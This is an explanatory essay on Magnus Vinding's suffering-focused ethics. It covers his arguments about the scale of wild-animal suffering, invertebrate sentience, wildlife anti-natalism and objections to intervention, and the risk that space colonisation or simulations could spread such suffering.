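# Magnus Vinding on wild-animal suffering and the long-term future

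## Why does Magnus Vinding regard suffering in nature as a grave moral problem?

Magnus Vinding is a philosopher who writes about how to reduce suffering in humans and all other beings that can suffer. His books include *Speciesism: Why It Is Wrong and the Implications of Rejecting It* (2015), *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) and *Reasoned Politics* (2022). In 2020 he co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which aims to reduce severe suffering while taking all sentient beings into account, according to Sentientism's profile *Magnus Vinding*. He often writes about wild animals because he thinks their lives contain most of the suffering on Earth.

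Wild-animal suffering is the suffering of animals that live outside human control, from causes such as hunger, disease, parasites, weather and predation. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Speciesism is unjustified discrimination against individuals because of their species. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. The essayist Brian Tomasik, on whom Vinding often draws, coined the term "suffering-focused ethics". Both men also write about s-risks, risks of future suffering on a scale far beyond what has existed on Earth.

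Vinding spreads his case about nature over several books and essays, but it comes down to four premises:

- Suffering matters equally, whoever undergoes it.
- Extreme suffering has overriding importance.
- Most sentient beings live in the wild.
- Many of them suffer severely.

The demand for impartiality is the most familiar of these. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) defends it with the argument from species overlap. Whatever trait people cite to justify caring less about animals, such as intelligence or the ability to take moral responsibility, some humans lack it too, and few people conclude that those humans' suffering counts for less. He compares caring only about humans to caring only about Norwegians, and adds that Norwegians make up a larger share of humanity than humans do of sentient beings. On the same grounds, he calls it speciesist to leave wild animals to their fate.

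### The priority of extreme suffering

His claim about extreme suffering is more contentious. In Chapter 4 of *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, he defends a "principle of sympathy for intense suffering". It applies when sufferers find an experience unbearable, meaning that they cannot consent to it even if they try their hardest, and also judge, even briefly, that no positive good could outweigh it. Vinding holds that minimising such moments should come before every other moral aim.

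Vinding reaches this position by starting from an everyday test. If someone thinks a pleasure is worth some pain, most people accept that it is. The test fails at the extremes, where such judgements can conflict. A person in agony may judge that nothing could make up for it, while a person in bliss may judge that the bliss would justify any agony. (Vinding doubts that such bliss exists, but allows for the possibility.) Since the test can't resolve this conflict, he sides with whoever is worst off.

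He thinks common sense tends to support this view. Suppose two children must either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off. One would love it, the other would find it very unpleasant, and neither would mind missing it. He suggests that most people would keep them off, arguably even if many more children would enjoy the ride. If enjoyment for some does not justify an unpleasant ride for one, then extreme pleasure is even less able to justify extreme suffering.

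The real case that best fits the principle is that of Dax Cowart, a pilot who suffered burns to two thirds of his skin in a gas explosion in 1973. Doctors treated him against his will for 14 months. He later earned a law degree, married and called his life happy, yet he still wished that he had died instead, and believed that no happiness could compensate for what he had gone through. Cowart's testimony shows that a person can still hold such a judgement after recovering. It does not settle what to think about people who go through agony and later decide that it was worth it, since the principle ranks their judgement in the worst moment above their calmer one. Vinding lets readers who object to this apply the principle only between different individuals, which he considers the more important case. For this version he can appeal to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that a benefit to one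 person cannot compensate for a harm to another. This restricted version is nearly all Vinding needs for wild animals, because those that flourish and those that die in agony are mostly different individuals.

Vinding accepts that, in theory, a split second of unendurable suffering is worse than any length of suffering that the subject finds endurable. He expects this choice to arise rarely, because long and intense suffering almost always becomes unbearable at some point. He also grants that on his principle it would have been better if the world had never existed. But he argued in *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering* (2015) that humanity should not aim for extinction, because people who want to minimise suffering have to engage with the world.

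Because animals cannot say whether they consent to what they feel, Vinding extends the principle to any animal whose suffering feels as bad as the suffering that humans judge impossible to outweigh. Much of his case about nature depends on this extension, and observers can only estimate where it applies.

### How many animals live in the wild

In *Ten Biases Against Prioritizing Wild-Animal Suffering*, Vinding estimates that there are at least a thousand wild vertebrates, and perhaps more than 100,000, for every vertebrate that people use and kill for food. Wild invertebrates outnumber wild vertebrates by at least ten thousand to one, and perhaps by more than ten million to one. Multiplying the two lower bounds gives ten million wild invertebrates for each vertebrate used and killed for food.

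Vinding thinks that even committed animal advocates fail to grasp this because people's feelings don't keep pace with large numbers, a bias called scope neglect. Advocates already argue that farmed animals deserve more attention than pets because there are about a hundred times as many of them. He points out that the same reasoning implies that wild animals deserve more attention still. He also argues that people care more about helping 10 individuals out of 10 than 10 out of 100, and any rescue in nature helps only a tiny fraction of the animals there. These biases would explain the neglect of wild animals if Vinding is right about their importance, but they are not evidence that he is right.

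In *Reasons to include insects in animal advocacy* (2022), Vinding lists progressively smaller and more numerous kinds of animals, with rough estimates of how many are alive at any one time.

| Animals | Number alive | Average neurons each | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed pigs | 780 million | 2.2 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Farmed chickens | 33 billion | 200 million | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Fish, mostly wild | 10¹⁵ | 1 million | 10²¹ |
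| Land arthropods (insects, spiders and their kin) | 10¹⁹ | 15,000 | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| Nematodes (roundworms) | 10²¹ | 300 | 3 × 10²³ |

At each step, the individual animal has fewer neurons, but the number of animals increases enough that the total number of neurons still rises. Vinding argues that people who favour chickens or fish because of their numbers need a reason to stop there. He does not treat neuron counts as moral weights or conclude that advocates should focus mainly on worms. Without a view of how neurons bear on suffering, the argument rests on the number of animals and the chance that each can suffer, so the neuron column matters less than its place in the table suggests.

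### Whether insects and worms can suffer

Vinding thinks confidence that animals feel pain should fall at each step from pigs to chickens, fish and insects. He sees no reason for a sudden drop between fish and insects, where many people would draw the line because the evidence for pain in invertebrates is weaker. Humans last shared an ancestor with pigs 100 to 125 million years ago, with chickens about 300 million years ago, with fish 400 to 485 million years ago and with insects about 575 million years ago. He treats kinship as weak evidence, which it must be, since humans are more closely related to starfish than to octopuses, and octopuses show far clearer signs of pain.

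Behaviour and nervous systems are a better guide, and he cites growing evidence of both kinds for insects. The notes to a podcast episode with Bob Fischer, *The case for including insects in our animal advocacy*, cite a review in which two insect orders met more criteria for pain than decapods, the group that includes crabs and lobsters. Yet in a British survey that Vinding cites, more than 80 percent of people believed that lobsters can feel pain and only about 56 percent believed it of ants, although ants have more than twice as many neurons. He suspects that size explains much of the gap.

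Vinding accepts a sharper drop in confidence that nematodes feel pain. Their nervous system consists mainly of a ring of nerve tissue quite unlike an insect's brain, and they lack the sodium channels that seem critical to pain signalling in other animals. He still calls the probability "non-negligible".

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding argues that a one percent chance that invertebrates can suffer intensely would be enough for their suffering to dominate that of vertebrates in expectation, when the number of possible sufferers is multiplied by the probability that they suffer. This holds for land arthropods, since one percent of 10¹⁹ is 10¹⁷, a hundred times the number of fish. The same reasoning is harder to reconcile with his view that nematodes deserve less concern than fish. Nematodes outnumber fish a million to one, so if expected numbers settled the matter, his view would be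 right only if a nematode were less than a millionth as likely as a fish to suffer intensely. He could answer that nematode pain, if it exists, is probably mild. He answers a similar worry about bacteria and atoms by supposing that the probability of suffering falls faster than the numbers rise. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured how fast credence should fall in either case.

### Why most animals die young

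Vinding also argues that wild animals suffer severely, which their numbers alone do not show. He points to animals that starve, carry parasites or die in a predator's jaws, sometimes over hours. Other writers made the more systematic argument, which concerns reproduction. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng raised it in 1995, Tomasik developed it in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009), and the philosopher Oscar Horta treated it more fully in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010). Vinding cites Tomasik and Horta for the facts about nature but judges for himself which of those facts matter most.

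A mouse may have 1,000 young in her lifetime, according to a figure that Tomasik quotes. If the population stays the same size, on average two of them survive to replace their parents, and the other 998 die before they can. Horta derives the general pattern from the standard equation for population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the size of the population, r its rate of reproduction and K the number of animals the environment can support. As N approaches K, the term in brackets falls to zero and growth stops. Deaths must then match births, and the more young a species produces, the larger the share that dies early.

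Elephants, whales and humans have few young and invest heavily in each, a strategy that biologists call K-selection. Under r-selection, parents have many young and invest little in each. Most animals, including most invertebrates, fish and amphibians, are closer to r-selection. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs, and Animal Ethics' *Wild animal suffering video course* puts some cane toad clutches at more than 25,000. Horta concludes that the typical sentient animal is a newborn that soon starves or is killed by a predator, having had little or no happiness.

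Many of these young may die before they can feel anything. Horta accounts for this in a calculation about Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. He assumes that there are a million adults, that each lays two million eggs, that each egg has a one in ten chance of becoming a young fish, that each young fish has a one in ten chance of being sentient, and that a sentient one suffers for ten seconds before it dies. That makes 200 billion seconds of expected suffering, or more than 6,300 years, each time the cod reproduce. (Counting only females as laying eggs would halve the total.) Tomasik gives reasons to think awareness begins early. Striped bass start hunting small crustaceans a few days after hatching, and skink embryos that sense a predator can burst from the egg within seconds and sprint away. Such behaviour makes sentience more likely but doesn't show how strongly these young animals feel.

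### The dispute over whether wild lives are good on balance

Heather Browning and Walter Veit (2023) accept that most animals die young, but argue in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* that many wild lives may well contain more pleasure than suffering. Most predators kill quickly, because prey left alive may escape, and shock may dull the pain. Rats that meet a cat become less sensitive to painful stimuli, an effect that disappears when researchers block the rats' own opioids. Animals that suffer hunger and cold also feel the pleasure of eating and the comfort of a warm den. They play, explore and form social bonds, and merely being alive may feel mildly good. The young that die almost immediately may have only dim awareness, since a capacity for suffering takes resources and does little for an animal whose survival depends mostly on luck.

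Tomasik had already responded to the point about shock. He notes that prey often struggles for minutes, and argues that if the body's painkillers made predation tolerable, the same reasoning would excuse brutal slaughter on farms. Neither side has much direct evidence of what dying animals feel.

Browning and Veit also rework Horta's cod example. On his assumptions, the two million eggs of one cod lead to 200,000 seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days. Two of the young live for 16 years each, or 11,680 days in total. Even if the suffering scores 100 out of 100 and the long lives average a barely positive 0.1, total happiness exceeds total suffering. Browning and Veit put the ratio at more than eight to one, but their own figures give about five to one. The result would also reverse if each death involved a minute of suffering instead of ten seconds.

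Theory does not settle whether suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature. Ng's 1995 paper appeared to prove that it must, but in 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found a mathematical error in the proof. The corrected model allows either result. Groff has since argued that the intuitive case for more suffering, based on how many animals die young, overlooks an evolutionary pressure included in the mathematics. Suffering burdens the organism, so natural selection may limit it in animals that mostly die young.

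Much of this dispute does not affect Vinding's position. Browning and Veit set aside moral views on which one individual's pleasure cannot be weighed against another's agony, and Vinding holds such a view. He adds up instances of extreme suffering but does not subtract happiness from the total. On his principle, one cod's sixteen contented years do not compensate for the suffering of a sibling that a predator tore apart. If one wild fish in a million were suffering extremely at a given moment, that would be a billion fish, however well the others were doing. Horta had already observed that the overall balance matters most to utilitarians who sum happiness and suffering, and much less to egalitarians and others who give priority to the worst off. The shortness of early deaths also makes little difference, since a brief moment of unendurable suffering is enough for Vinding's principle to apply.

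A separate doubt is how intensely insects can suffer. Vinding agrees that small pains never add up to something worse than extreme suffering, so his case requires that some insects suffer terribly; trillions of mildly uncomfortable ones would not be enough. He argues that there is a real chance that insects can suffer this much, and that among so many animals the worst experiences possible for an insect must occur very often. To test readers' confidence, he asks them to choose between one day as a chicken in a battery cage and a million days of dying repeatedly as an insect, by burning or crushing. He thinks few people would find the choice easy. He may well be right, but reluctance to take the gamble reflects uncertainty about insects and is poor evidence of what they feel.

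Someone who believes that happiness can compensate for extreme suffering has to take the balance between happiness and suffering in nature more seriously than Vinding does. The problem remains even on that view, since Browning and Veit themselves hold that nature contains a great deal of suffering and that nobody should ignore it. Better measurement of welfare would help both sides. Wild Animal Initiative, a research organisation, warns that scientists often assume that physiological markers such as stress hormones reflect an animal's welfare, when they first need to validate each marker against conditions likely to feel good or bad to the animal.

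## Why does he reject the idea that nature should be left alone?

Many people accept that wild animals suffer and still think that humans should leave nature alone. Vinding calls this attitude speciesist. In *The Speciesism of Leaving Nature Alone* (2017), he starts from the claim that discriminating by species is no more justified than discriminating by race or gender. From there, he thinks, it "follows quite directly" that refusing to help animals in nature is indefensible. Chapter 11 of *Suffering-Focused Ethics* supplies the steps in between:

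- Species membership is no reason to give an individual's suffering less weight.
- People ought to help humans who face famine or natural disaster, even if they did nothing to cause it.
- Wild animals also face hunger, disease and injury.
- So people ought to help wild animals when they can.

*Refusing Help and Inflicting Harm* (2015), a journal article, also derives the aim of helping animals in nature from the rejection of speciesism.

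The argument depends mostly on the second step. Few people would accept "it's natural" as a reason to ignore a human famine, though people often say it about suffering in the wild. Raal (2022) makes this point in *Better Never to Have Been in the Wild* with the example of a distant country where thousands of people die each year from starvation and preventable disease. Most people would be appalled at the suggestion that outsiders should leave them free to sort out their own struggles.

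Vinding's argument works well against anyone whose only reason for not helping is that the victims are animals or that the harm is natural. It doesn't answer reasons that apply to humans too. The philosopher Clare Palmer, for example, holds that duties to assist arise from relationships and past involvement, such as breeding animals to depend on people or destroying their habitat. Someone can hold this view without speciesism if they apply it to humans as well, but then they must say that nobody owes help to an isolated human community dying of a plague, which most people would reject. Another reason that applies to humans too is that nobody owes them help that would probably make things worse. The argument therefore supports a duty to help where help is possible and does more good than harm, and much of the dispute is about how often that is the case.

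### Why non-intervention appeals to people

Vinding thinks that two biases explain much of the appeal of non-intervention. One is perpetrator bias, the tendency to care more about suffering when someone causes it on purpose. He observes that people feel more outrage at a farm worker who throws piglets onto a concrete floor than at factory farming as a whole, which causes far more suffering. Suffering in nature usually has no culprit. He considers this the great blind spot of most vegans.

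The other is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm that people allow more leniently than harm that they cause. Vinding asks readers to imagine being offered $100 on condition that someone undergoes an hour of the worst possible torture. Few would defend accepting. He then asks them to imagine that giving up $100 would prevent an hour of torture that would otherwise happen. Refusing to pay seems much less bad than taking the money, yet the outcomes are almost identical. He rejects the explanation that each extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, since nobody would find the first offer acceptable just because they had $100 less.

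In *Ten Biases Against Prioritizing Wild-Animal Suffering*, Vinding names habit and exposure as further sources of bias. The animal rights movement has almost always concentrated on animals that people exploit, and activists tend to adopt their peers' views. Nearly all the distressing footage they watch shows farmed animals. He doubts that activists would have the same priorities if more than 99 percent of it showed wild animals, which is roughly their share of all animals.

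Explaining why people hold a principle does not show that the principle is false. Many philosophers believe on reflection that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and they could say that the two $100 cases feel different because they differ morally. Vinding treats the tendency as a bias for people who want to bring about the best outcomes, so people with other aims need not accept the label. But he doesn't have to refute them, because a person can think that harming is worse than failing to help and still believe in a strong duty to relieve terrible suffering, as most people do about famine. The charge of bias has more force against his main audience, animal advocates and effective altruists who already say that all suffering matters equally.

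### Wildlife anti-natalism

The title of the 2017 essay continues with *the Theoretical Case for "Wildlife Anti-Natalism"*. This is the view that it would be better, other things equal, if wild animals facing lives of suffering were not born. Anti-natalism is more familiar as a view about humans, and its best-known defender is the philosopher David Benatar. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. According to Raal, Vinding applies this kind of thinking to wildlife.

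In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), Vinding explains why he sees no tragedy in a life that never begins. He believed the opposite when he was a classical utilitarian, someone who wants to maximise happiness minus suffering. He reasoned that death is bad and results in less sentient life, so failing to create a happy individual, which has the same result, must be just as bad. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, not because experience stops, which also happens every night during sleep. Failing to create someone is therefore not bad in the same way, since an individual who never exists has no preferences to frustrate.

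For the same reason, wildlife anti-natalism doesn't imply that people should kill the animals already alive. Raal borrows Benatar's distinction between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. A life too bad to be worth starting can still be worth continuing, because an animal that exists has an interest in its own future. Raal cites squirrels that bury nuts to eat later as evidence that some animals look ahead.

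Raal defends a weaker view than Vinding's, and on different grounds. Raal doubts that pain always matters more than pleasure, but argues that most wild lives contain more bad experiences than good ones. Browning and Veit dispute that claim. Their objection is less of a problem for Vinding, because he does not think that one animal's contentment can make up for another's agony. But he must then also accept that a world without contented wild animals would lack nothing that could justify the agony of the others. Anyone who values creating happy lives will resist that conclusion.

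The case for fewer births is theoretical in that it does not include a safe way to achieve them. Raal notes that ecosystems need some wild animals, such as pollinators, and that humans and other animals depend on ecosystems. He would therefore prevent most wild births but not all, and would accept reproduction if life in nature became much less cruel. The methods are at an early stage. People have given contraceptive vaccines to more than 85 wildlife species, including wild horses, urban deer, bison and African elephants, and gene editing might one day make a species produce mostly males. Raal warns that rushed interventions could do more harm than good. It is also hard to see how anyone could vaccinate fish and insects, the animals Vinding is mostly concerned about.

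Reducing births wouldn't necessarily empty habitats. If the mouse had 100 young instead of 1,000, and the population stayed the same size, an average of 98 rather than 998 would die before they could replace their parents. But other animals might eat the leftover food and have more young. Researchers would need to trace those effects through the ecosystem to know whether total suffering had fallen.

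### Why he does not campaign against human births

In *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, Vinding (2021) is sceptical that people who want less suffering should also urge humans not to have children. He borrows the idea of "suspicious convergence" and illustrates it with an imaginary conversation. Oliver concludes that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too. This would be a remarkable coincidence, and so would finding that discouraging human births was also the best way to reduce the suffering of all sentient beings.

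Vinding also thinks that anti-natalists count only some of the effects of having fewer children. Benatar mentions the animals that suffer when people destroy their habitat, but not those that would have been born and suffered there if it had remained. If fewer people means more wild animals, then persuading people to have fewer children could increase suffering, a result that Tomasik considers plausible. Räsänen (2023), in *Should vegans have children*, argues that vegans should not have children because humans suffer and vegans believe in avoiding unnecessary suffering. On Vinding's approach, human suffering is only one of the effects to consider.

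Vinding admits that his analysis is incomplete, and he doesn't conclude that people should have more children. A full estimate would have to cover what people eat, how they use land and which animals replace those that disappear. He suggests that anti-natalists could do more good by defending anti-natalism for wild animals, which he considers easier to justify and more important. His warning about coincidences also applies here, since it would be surprising if the first alternative to come to mind were the best one. He therefore recommends open-ended research into how to reduce suffering.

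This reasoning fits his 2015 argument against aiming for human extinction, in which he said that reducing suffering requires engaging with the world. If humans disappeared, animals would go on starving and eating one another, and the only species that has begun to think about helping them would be gone. In the 2021 essay, he lists failing to reduce existing suffering among the main ways the future could go badly. His argument depends on surviving humans using their power well, which he does not take for granted. He also warns that they could create new sources of suffering.

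### Can anyone help?

A common objection is that the problem is intractable. The philosophers Nicolas Delon and Duncan Purves defended a careful version of this objection in *Wild Animal Suffering Is Intractable* (2018). They accept that suffering gives people a reason to prevent it, but argue that ecosystems are so complex that nobody has good grounds to predict whether a large intervention would reduce suffering or make it worse.

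Vinding replies that humans already affect huge numbers of wild animals, for example through environmental policy, and that environmental groups have shown people can change such policies. He adds that people can help indirectly by arguing against speciesism and building a research field. He also compares the problem with human poverty, which is hard to solve but which people respond to by studying it more rather than giving up.

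His point about policy shows that "do nothing" is rarely an option, because any decision about a forest or a river will affect the animals in it. But it does not show that anyone can tell which decision would cause less suffering, and Delon and Purves doubt that anyone can. The comparison with poverty also has a weakness, because insects and fish, unlike poor people, can't say whether help has worked. Helping one species also affects others. Rescuing a fox, for example, harms the mice it later eats.

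Vinding's call for research is a stronger reply because it does not require him to know the answers yet. Delon and Purves conclude that large interventions would need models that can predict the effects on ecosystems and animal wellbeing. They and Vinding are closer on what to do next than their titles suggest.

### The value of wild nature

Conservationists may answer that nature has a value of its own, separate from the welfare of individual animals. Raal cites the ecologist Aldo Leopold, who judged acts by whether they help keep the whole community of living things intact, stable and beautiful. Other environmental thinkers value nature's independence from humans, and think it matters more as human influence spreads.

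*Understanding rewilding* uses British projects to show how environmentalism and anti-speciesism conflict over rewilding, which restores land so that natural processes can shape it again. Environmentalists may welcome a growing animal population without asking how its members live and die. Raal compares this with judging how well chickens are doing by how many there are, when most of them live on factory farms.

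Vinding says that environmental groups have routinely pushed for policies that are "profoundly speciesist and harmful" to animals. He thinks animal advocates often support such policies without realising that environmental ethics and animal ethics can conflict. Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to individuals rather than species* supports this view by arguing that a species has no wellbeing and so cannot suffer when it disappears, while the individuals that people sacrifice to save it can. It adds that people who defend biodiversity for its beauty or scientific interest are appealing to human benefits, not to any value biodiversity has in itself.

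This argument persuades people who already think that only wellbeing has value in itself. Someone who values wildness for its own sake can agree that a species feels nothing and still regard its loss as bad. It is more effective to ask how much suffering such values could justify. If people were starving in an untouched forest, few people would withhold food to keep the forest independent of outsiders. Anyone who gives animal suffering serious weight then has to explain why wildness should count for so much more when the victims are animals. Vinding gives extreme suffering priority over every other value. People who reject that priority can still favour some interventions and oppose others, depending on how much suffering they prevent and how much they reduce wildness.

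### Animals' freedom

The philosopher Tom Regan thought that wildlife management should defend wild animals "in the possession of their rights", according to Reducing Suffering's *Does the animal rights movement encourage wilderness preservation*. On this view, managing wild animals' lives could wrong them even if it made them happier.

This objection is more serious for some interventions than for others. A vaccine barely limits an animal's freedom, and an animal too sick to move has little freedom to protect. Controlling the fertility of whole populations is harder to justify. Vinding supports his main argument by comparing animals with humans, but here the comparison weakens his case, because most people would oppose forced sterilisation for humans even if their children were likely to have terrible lives.

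According to Raal, Vinding replies that force would be unnecessary with humans, because governments could promote family planning instead. Raal adds that forced sterilisation would spread fear among humans but not among animals, and that people already neuter cats and dogs for the animals' welfare. These differences are real, but they concern practical consequences, so someone who believes that animals have a right to control their own reproduction whatever the consequences could reject both replies. That belief would still give them no reason to oppose feeding a starving animal or treating an injured one.

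### What he recommends now

Vinding's practical advice is more modest than his theory. In 2020 he wrote that it was unclear what direct interventions could achieve at that point. He mentions that the philosopher David Pearce wants to use advanced technology to build a "pan-species welfare state", but he does not make his own case depend on it. For now, he recommends:

- research on how to help wild animals on a large scale;
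- advocacy against speciesism and for neglected animals such as fish and insects;
- environmental policies that take the interests of individual animals into account;
- small-scale help, such as vaccination and care for injured animals.

Vinding believes that advocates underestimate how open the public is to these ideas. Veganism requires people to change their habits, while most people have little personal stake in leaving wild animals without help. As evidence, he quotes Horta's account of talks at high schools, where audiences widely accepted rescuing trapped animals, sheltering orphans, treating and vaccinating the sick, and feeding animals at risk of starvation. Horta left out radical interventions, so his experience is weak evidence of how people would react to wildlife anti-natalism. Raal expects fierce opposition to any proposal to reduce wild populations drastically.

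Vinding's commitment to cooperation matters here because he disagrees with so many people about nature. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, he advises people to look for ways to reduce suffering that most others would support. One possible example is contraception for overcrowded wildlife, which Raal presents as an alternative to culling and to introducing predators, and which conservationists may prefer too. Vinding also warns against alienating people. He estimates that humanity's values are perhaps 30 degrees away from the goal of reducing suffering, not 180, so there may be much more to lose than to gain if those values change.

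He is equally firm that believing an empty world would be better does not justify harming people or destroying ecosystems. He argues that people who want to reduce suffering should keep strictly to non-aggression, honesty and "do no harm", though he allows defence against aggressors. Hostile behaviour drives away potential supporters and makes cooperation harder. He also cites the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld, who argued that people who treat moral rules as rules of thumb will break them whenever self-interest distorts their calculations, even if they calculate sincerely. Vinding defends non-violence largely by its consequences, so a critic might fear that he would abandon it if violence seemed to have better ones. Mayerfeld's point is his best answer, because it gives someone who thinks violence would reduce suffering particular reason to distrust that conclusion.

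## Could future civilisations spread wild-animal suffering beyond Earth or recreate it?

In *Ten Biases Against Prioritizing Wild-Animal Suffering*, Vinding warns that wild-animal suffering, so far known only on Earth, could spread to space. He calls this "one of the least speculative s-risks" because some people already want humanity to take nature to space and concrete proposals for doing so exist.

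"Least speculative" only compares this risk with other s-risks, many of which involve kinds of mind that nobody has yet built. In *Reasoned Politics*, Vinding grants that spreading wild animals to other planets may not be particularly likely, but argues that people should still try to prevent it because so much is at stake. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, he writes that space could hold more than ten million times as much suffering as Earth. He thinks an s-risk would only require humanity to colonise space on a large scale while caring too little about suffering.

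He has written little about wildlife in space specifically. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* gives it one footnote, which mentions that some environmentalists may value it, and *Reasoned Politics* gives it a paragraph. In both places he cites Tomasik, and most of the detail about how it might happen comes from Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*

### Animals that have already left Earth

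In *Reasons to include insects in animal advocacy*, Vinding argues that small invertebrates are among the animals people are most likely to send into space in large numbers, partly because they may survive better in extreme environments. Fruit flies, crickets and wasps have already been to space. In 2019 a lander built by the Israeli organisation SpaceIL crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dehydrated tardigrades, tiny invertebrates that can survive drying out and exposure to space. In *The Ethics of Sending Life to the Moon and Beyond*, Silk (2019) thought some might still be alive in a dormant state. Vinding mentioned similar speculation in *Reasoned Politics*, but later wrote that probably none survived. Horta and Rozas (2024) point out in *Animals and Longtermism* that any survivors would have lacked the resources to thrive.

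The crash shows that a private organisation can send animals to another world with little public debate, which was one of Silk's worries, but it is weak evidence of future suffering. A tardigrade has about 200 neurons, fewer than the nematodes whose capacity for pain Vinding doubts, and none of these flights founded a wild population. The animals best able to survive in space may also be among those least likely to suffer intensely, which complicates his prediction. Insects are more likely to suffer, but most need air, warmth and food.

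### Terraforming

Terraforming would alter another planet so that Earth-like life could live there. On Mars, engineers would have to change the atmosphere and introduce hardy microbes, then perhaps plants, and eventually animals. Tomasik cites Martyn Fogg, who wrote in 2011 that the idea was slowly gaining respectability, though he thought a Mars with animals would probably remain a distant prospect. Fogg pointed out that the early stages would be useful in themselves, because a denser atmosphere would shield settlers from cosmic rays, help aircraft fly and reduce the need for pressure suits. People could therefore begin terraforming for practical reasons, without having decided to create wild animals.

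*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a paper on the ethics of creating new biospheres, names Carl Sagan, Robert Zubrin and Elon Musk as supporters of the idea, and also lists researchers who doubt that terraforming is achievable. Even if it is, it would not require animals, since microbes and wind-pollinated plants could produce oxygen and food. Animals would arrive only if people chose to bring them or failed to keep them out.

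Mars has about as much surface as Earth has dry land. If land animals became as common there as they are here, the total number would roughly double. On Vinding's view, that would add a vast amount of suffering, especially if it lasted for millions of years, but a doubling is far below his factor of ten million. To approach that factor, people would have to create ecosystems on a great many worlds.

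### Directed panspermia

Directed panspermia, the deliberate sending of life to other worlds, might reach many of them. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed it in 1973 as a possible origin of life on Earth. In Tomasik's summary, they imagined a distant civilisation launching a mix of microbes with different needs, so that some would suit the planet where they landed. At a thousandth of the speed of light, a rocket could travel 100,000 light years in 100 million years. Crick and Orgel advised humanity not to infect other planets before learning more about whether life already exists elsewhere.

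Others are keener to spread life. Michael Mautner defends "panbiotic ethics", which aims to fill the galaxy with as much life as possible. He measures success by the mass of living matter added up over time, so a tonne of life that lasts a thousand years counts as a million kilogram-years, whether it consists of bacteria or starving fish. Mautner also says that quality matters and that people may wish to maximise conscious life, but from Vinding's point of view, maximising conscious life could make things worse. Mautner argues that organisms reveal life's purpose by striving to survive and reproduce. Tomasik replies that this confuses what living things tend to do with what people should aim for. Claudius Gros, who proposed a "Genesis Project" to seed planets, finds life beautiful and wants to give it a chance to flourish, even if no human ever sees the result.

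Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, think humans could soon attempt directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other planets with microbes, and might even succeed. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, sees strong reasons to doubt that anything as simple as a bacterium suffers, so the concern is that the microbes could evolve into sentient animals. They would first have to survive the journey and settle on a habitable planet. Evolution took roughly three billion years to produce animals on Earth, and nobody knows how often it does so.

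It could also happen by accident. Horta and Rozas note that nobody can completely sterilise a spacecraft, so every exploratory mission carries microbes into space. Most of the microbes probably die or stay dormant, but a long-lived colony on a habitable world might be impossible to remove by the time anyone noticed it.

### Enclosed habitats

People could also take smaller ecosystems with them inside sealed settlements. Tomasik notes, again following Fogg, that a self-sustaining colony would avoid the enormous cost of shipping supplies from Earth. So settlers would have reason to grow plants and recycle waste, perhaps with the help of pollinating insects and soil worms and mites. Some might also want woods or ponds for pleasure.

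Vinding does not separately discuss wildlife in space habitats in his passages on space. People would have more control over these animals than over those in a forest, so they could more easily protect the larger ones from hunger and disease, but few settlers would monitor tiny animals such as mites. Total suffering would probably stay small compared with that on a terraformed planet, unless people built enormous numbers of habitats. But this route needs the least new technology, and it could get people used to the idea that a good settlement includes wildlife.

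### Simulated ecosystems and digital minds

Vinding suggests that work on wild-animal suffering today might also help prevent future "analogs" of it, but he does not say what these would be. One candidate is Tomasik's scenario of a computer simulation of nature in which the animals have digital brains complex enough to feel pain.

Tomasik imagines nature lovers exploring a virtual version of Earth's past where wild animals consciously suffer when predators eat them. Such animals might also appear in the background of virtual worlds unrelated to nature, like an insect caught in a spider's web in a living room. Game designers might invent fantasy creatures for players to fight. Biologists might run large simulations to study evolution, and some environmentalists might simulate nature for its own sake, with no human watching.

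Not all of these motives require simulated animals that suffer. A game only needs its monsters to look hurt, and designers can already do that without giving them minds. The scientific motive is more troubling, because a researcher who wants to know how animals really behave may have reason to copy their brains in detail. Even then, the simulated animals would suffer only if digital minds can be sentient.

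In Chapter 11 of *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding discusses artificial minds. He begins with an experiment in which scientists partially revived the brains of dead pigs. The pigs reportedly did not regain consciousness, but he thinks it hard to rule out some fleeting experience. He warns that minds without bodies could far outnumber all others in the future, and that people may neglect them because they have no face and cannot scream. Economic competition might lead people to create them in vast numbers, as it did with animals in factory farms. In Chapter 14 he adds that AI systems could cause human extinction and then suffering on an astronomical scale. Neither chapter discusses Tomasik's scenario of simulated ecosystems, although Vinding's concern for digital minds would cover it.

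Vinding treats digital sentience as a serious possibility, not a certainty. In *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (2021), he interviewed David Pearce, who doubts that digital computers can be sentient. The interview centres on the binding problem, which is how the brain's many separate processes form one unified experience. Vinding said that many people treat digital sentience as a foregone conclusion, and that even slightly better views on it could be valuable. The question remains open. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveys the objections to digital consciousness, and its authors disagree about the strength of those objections.

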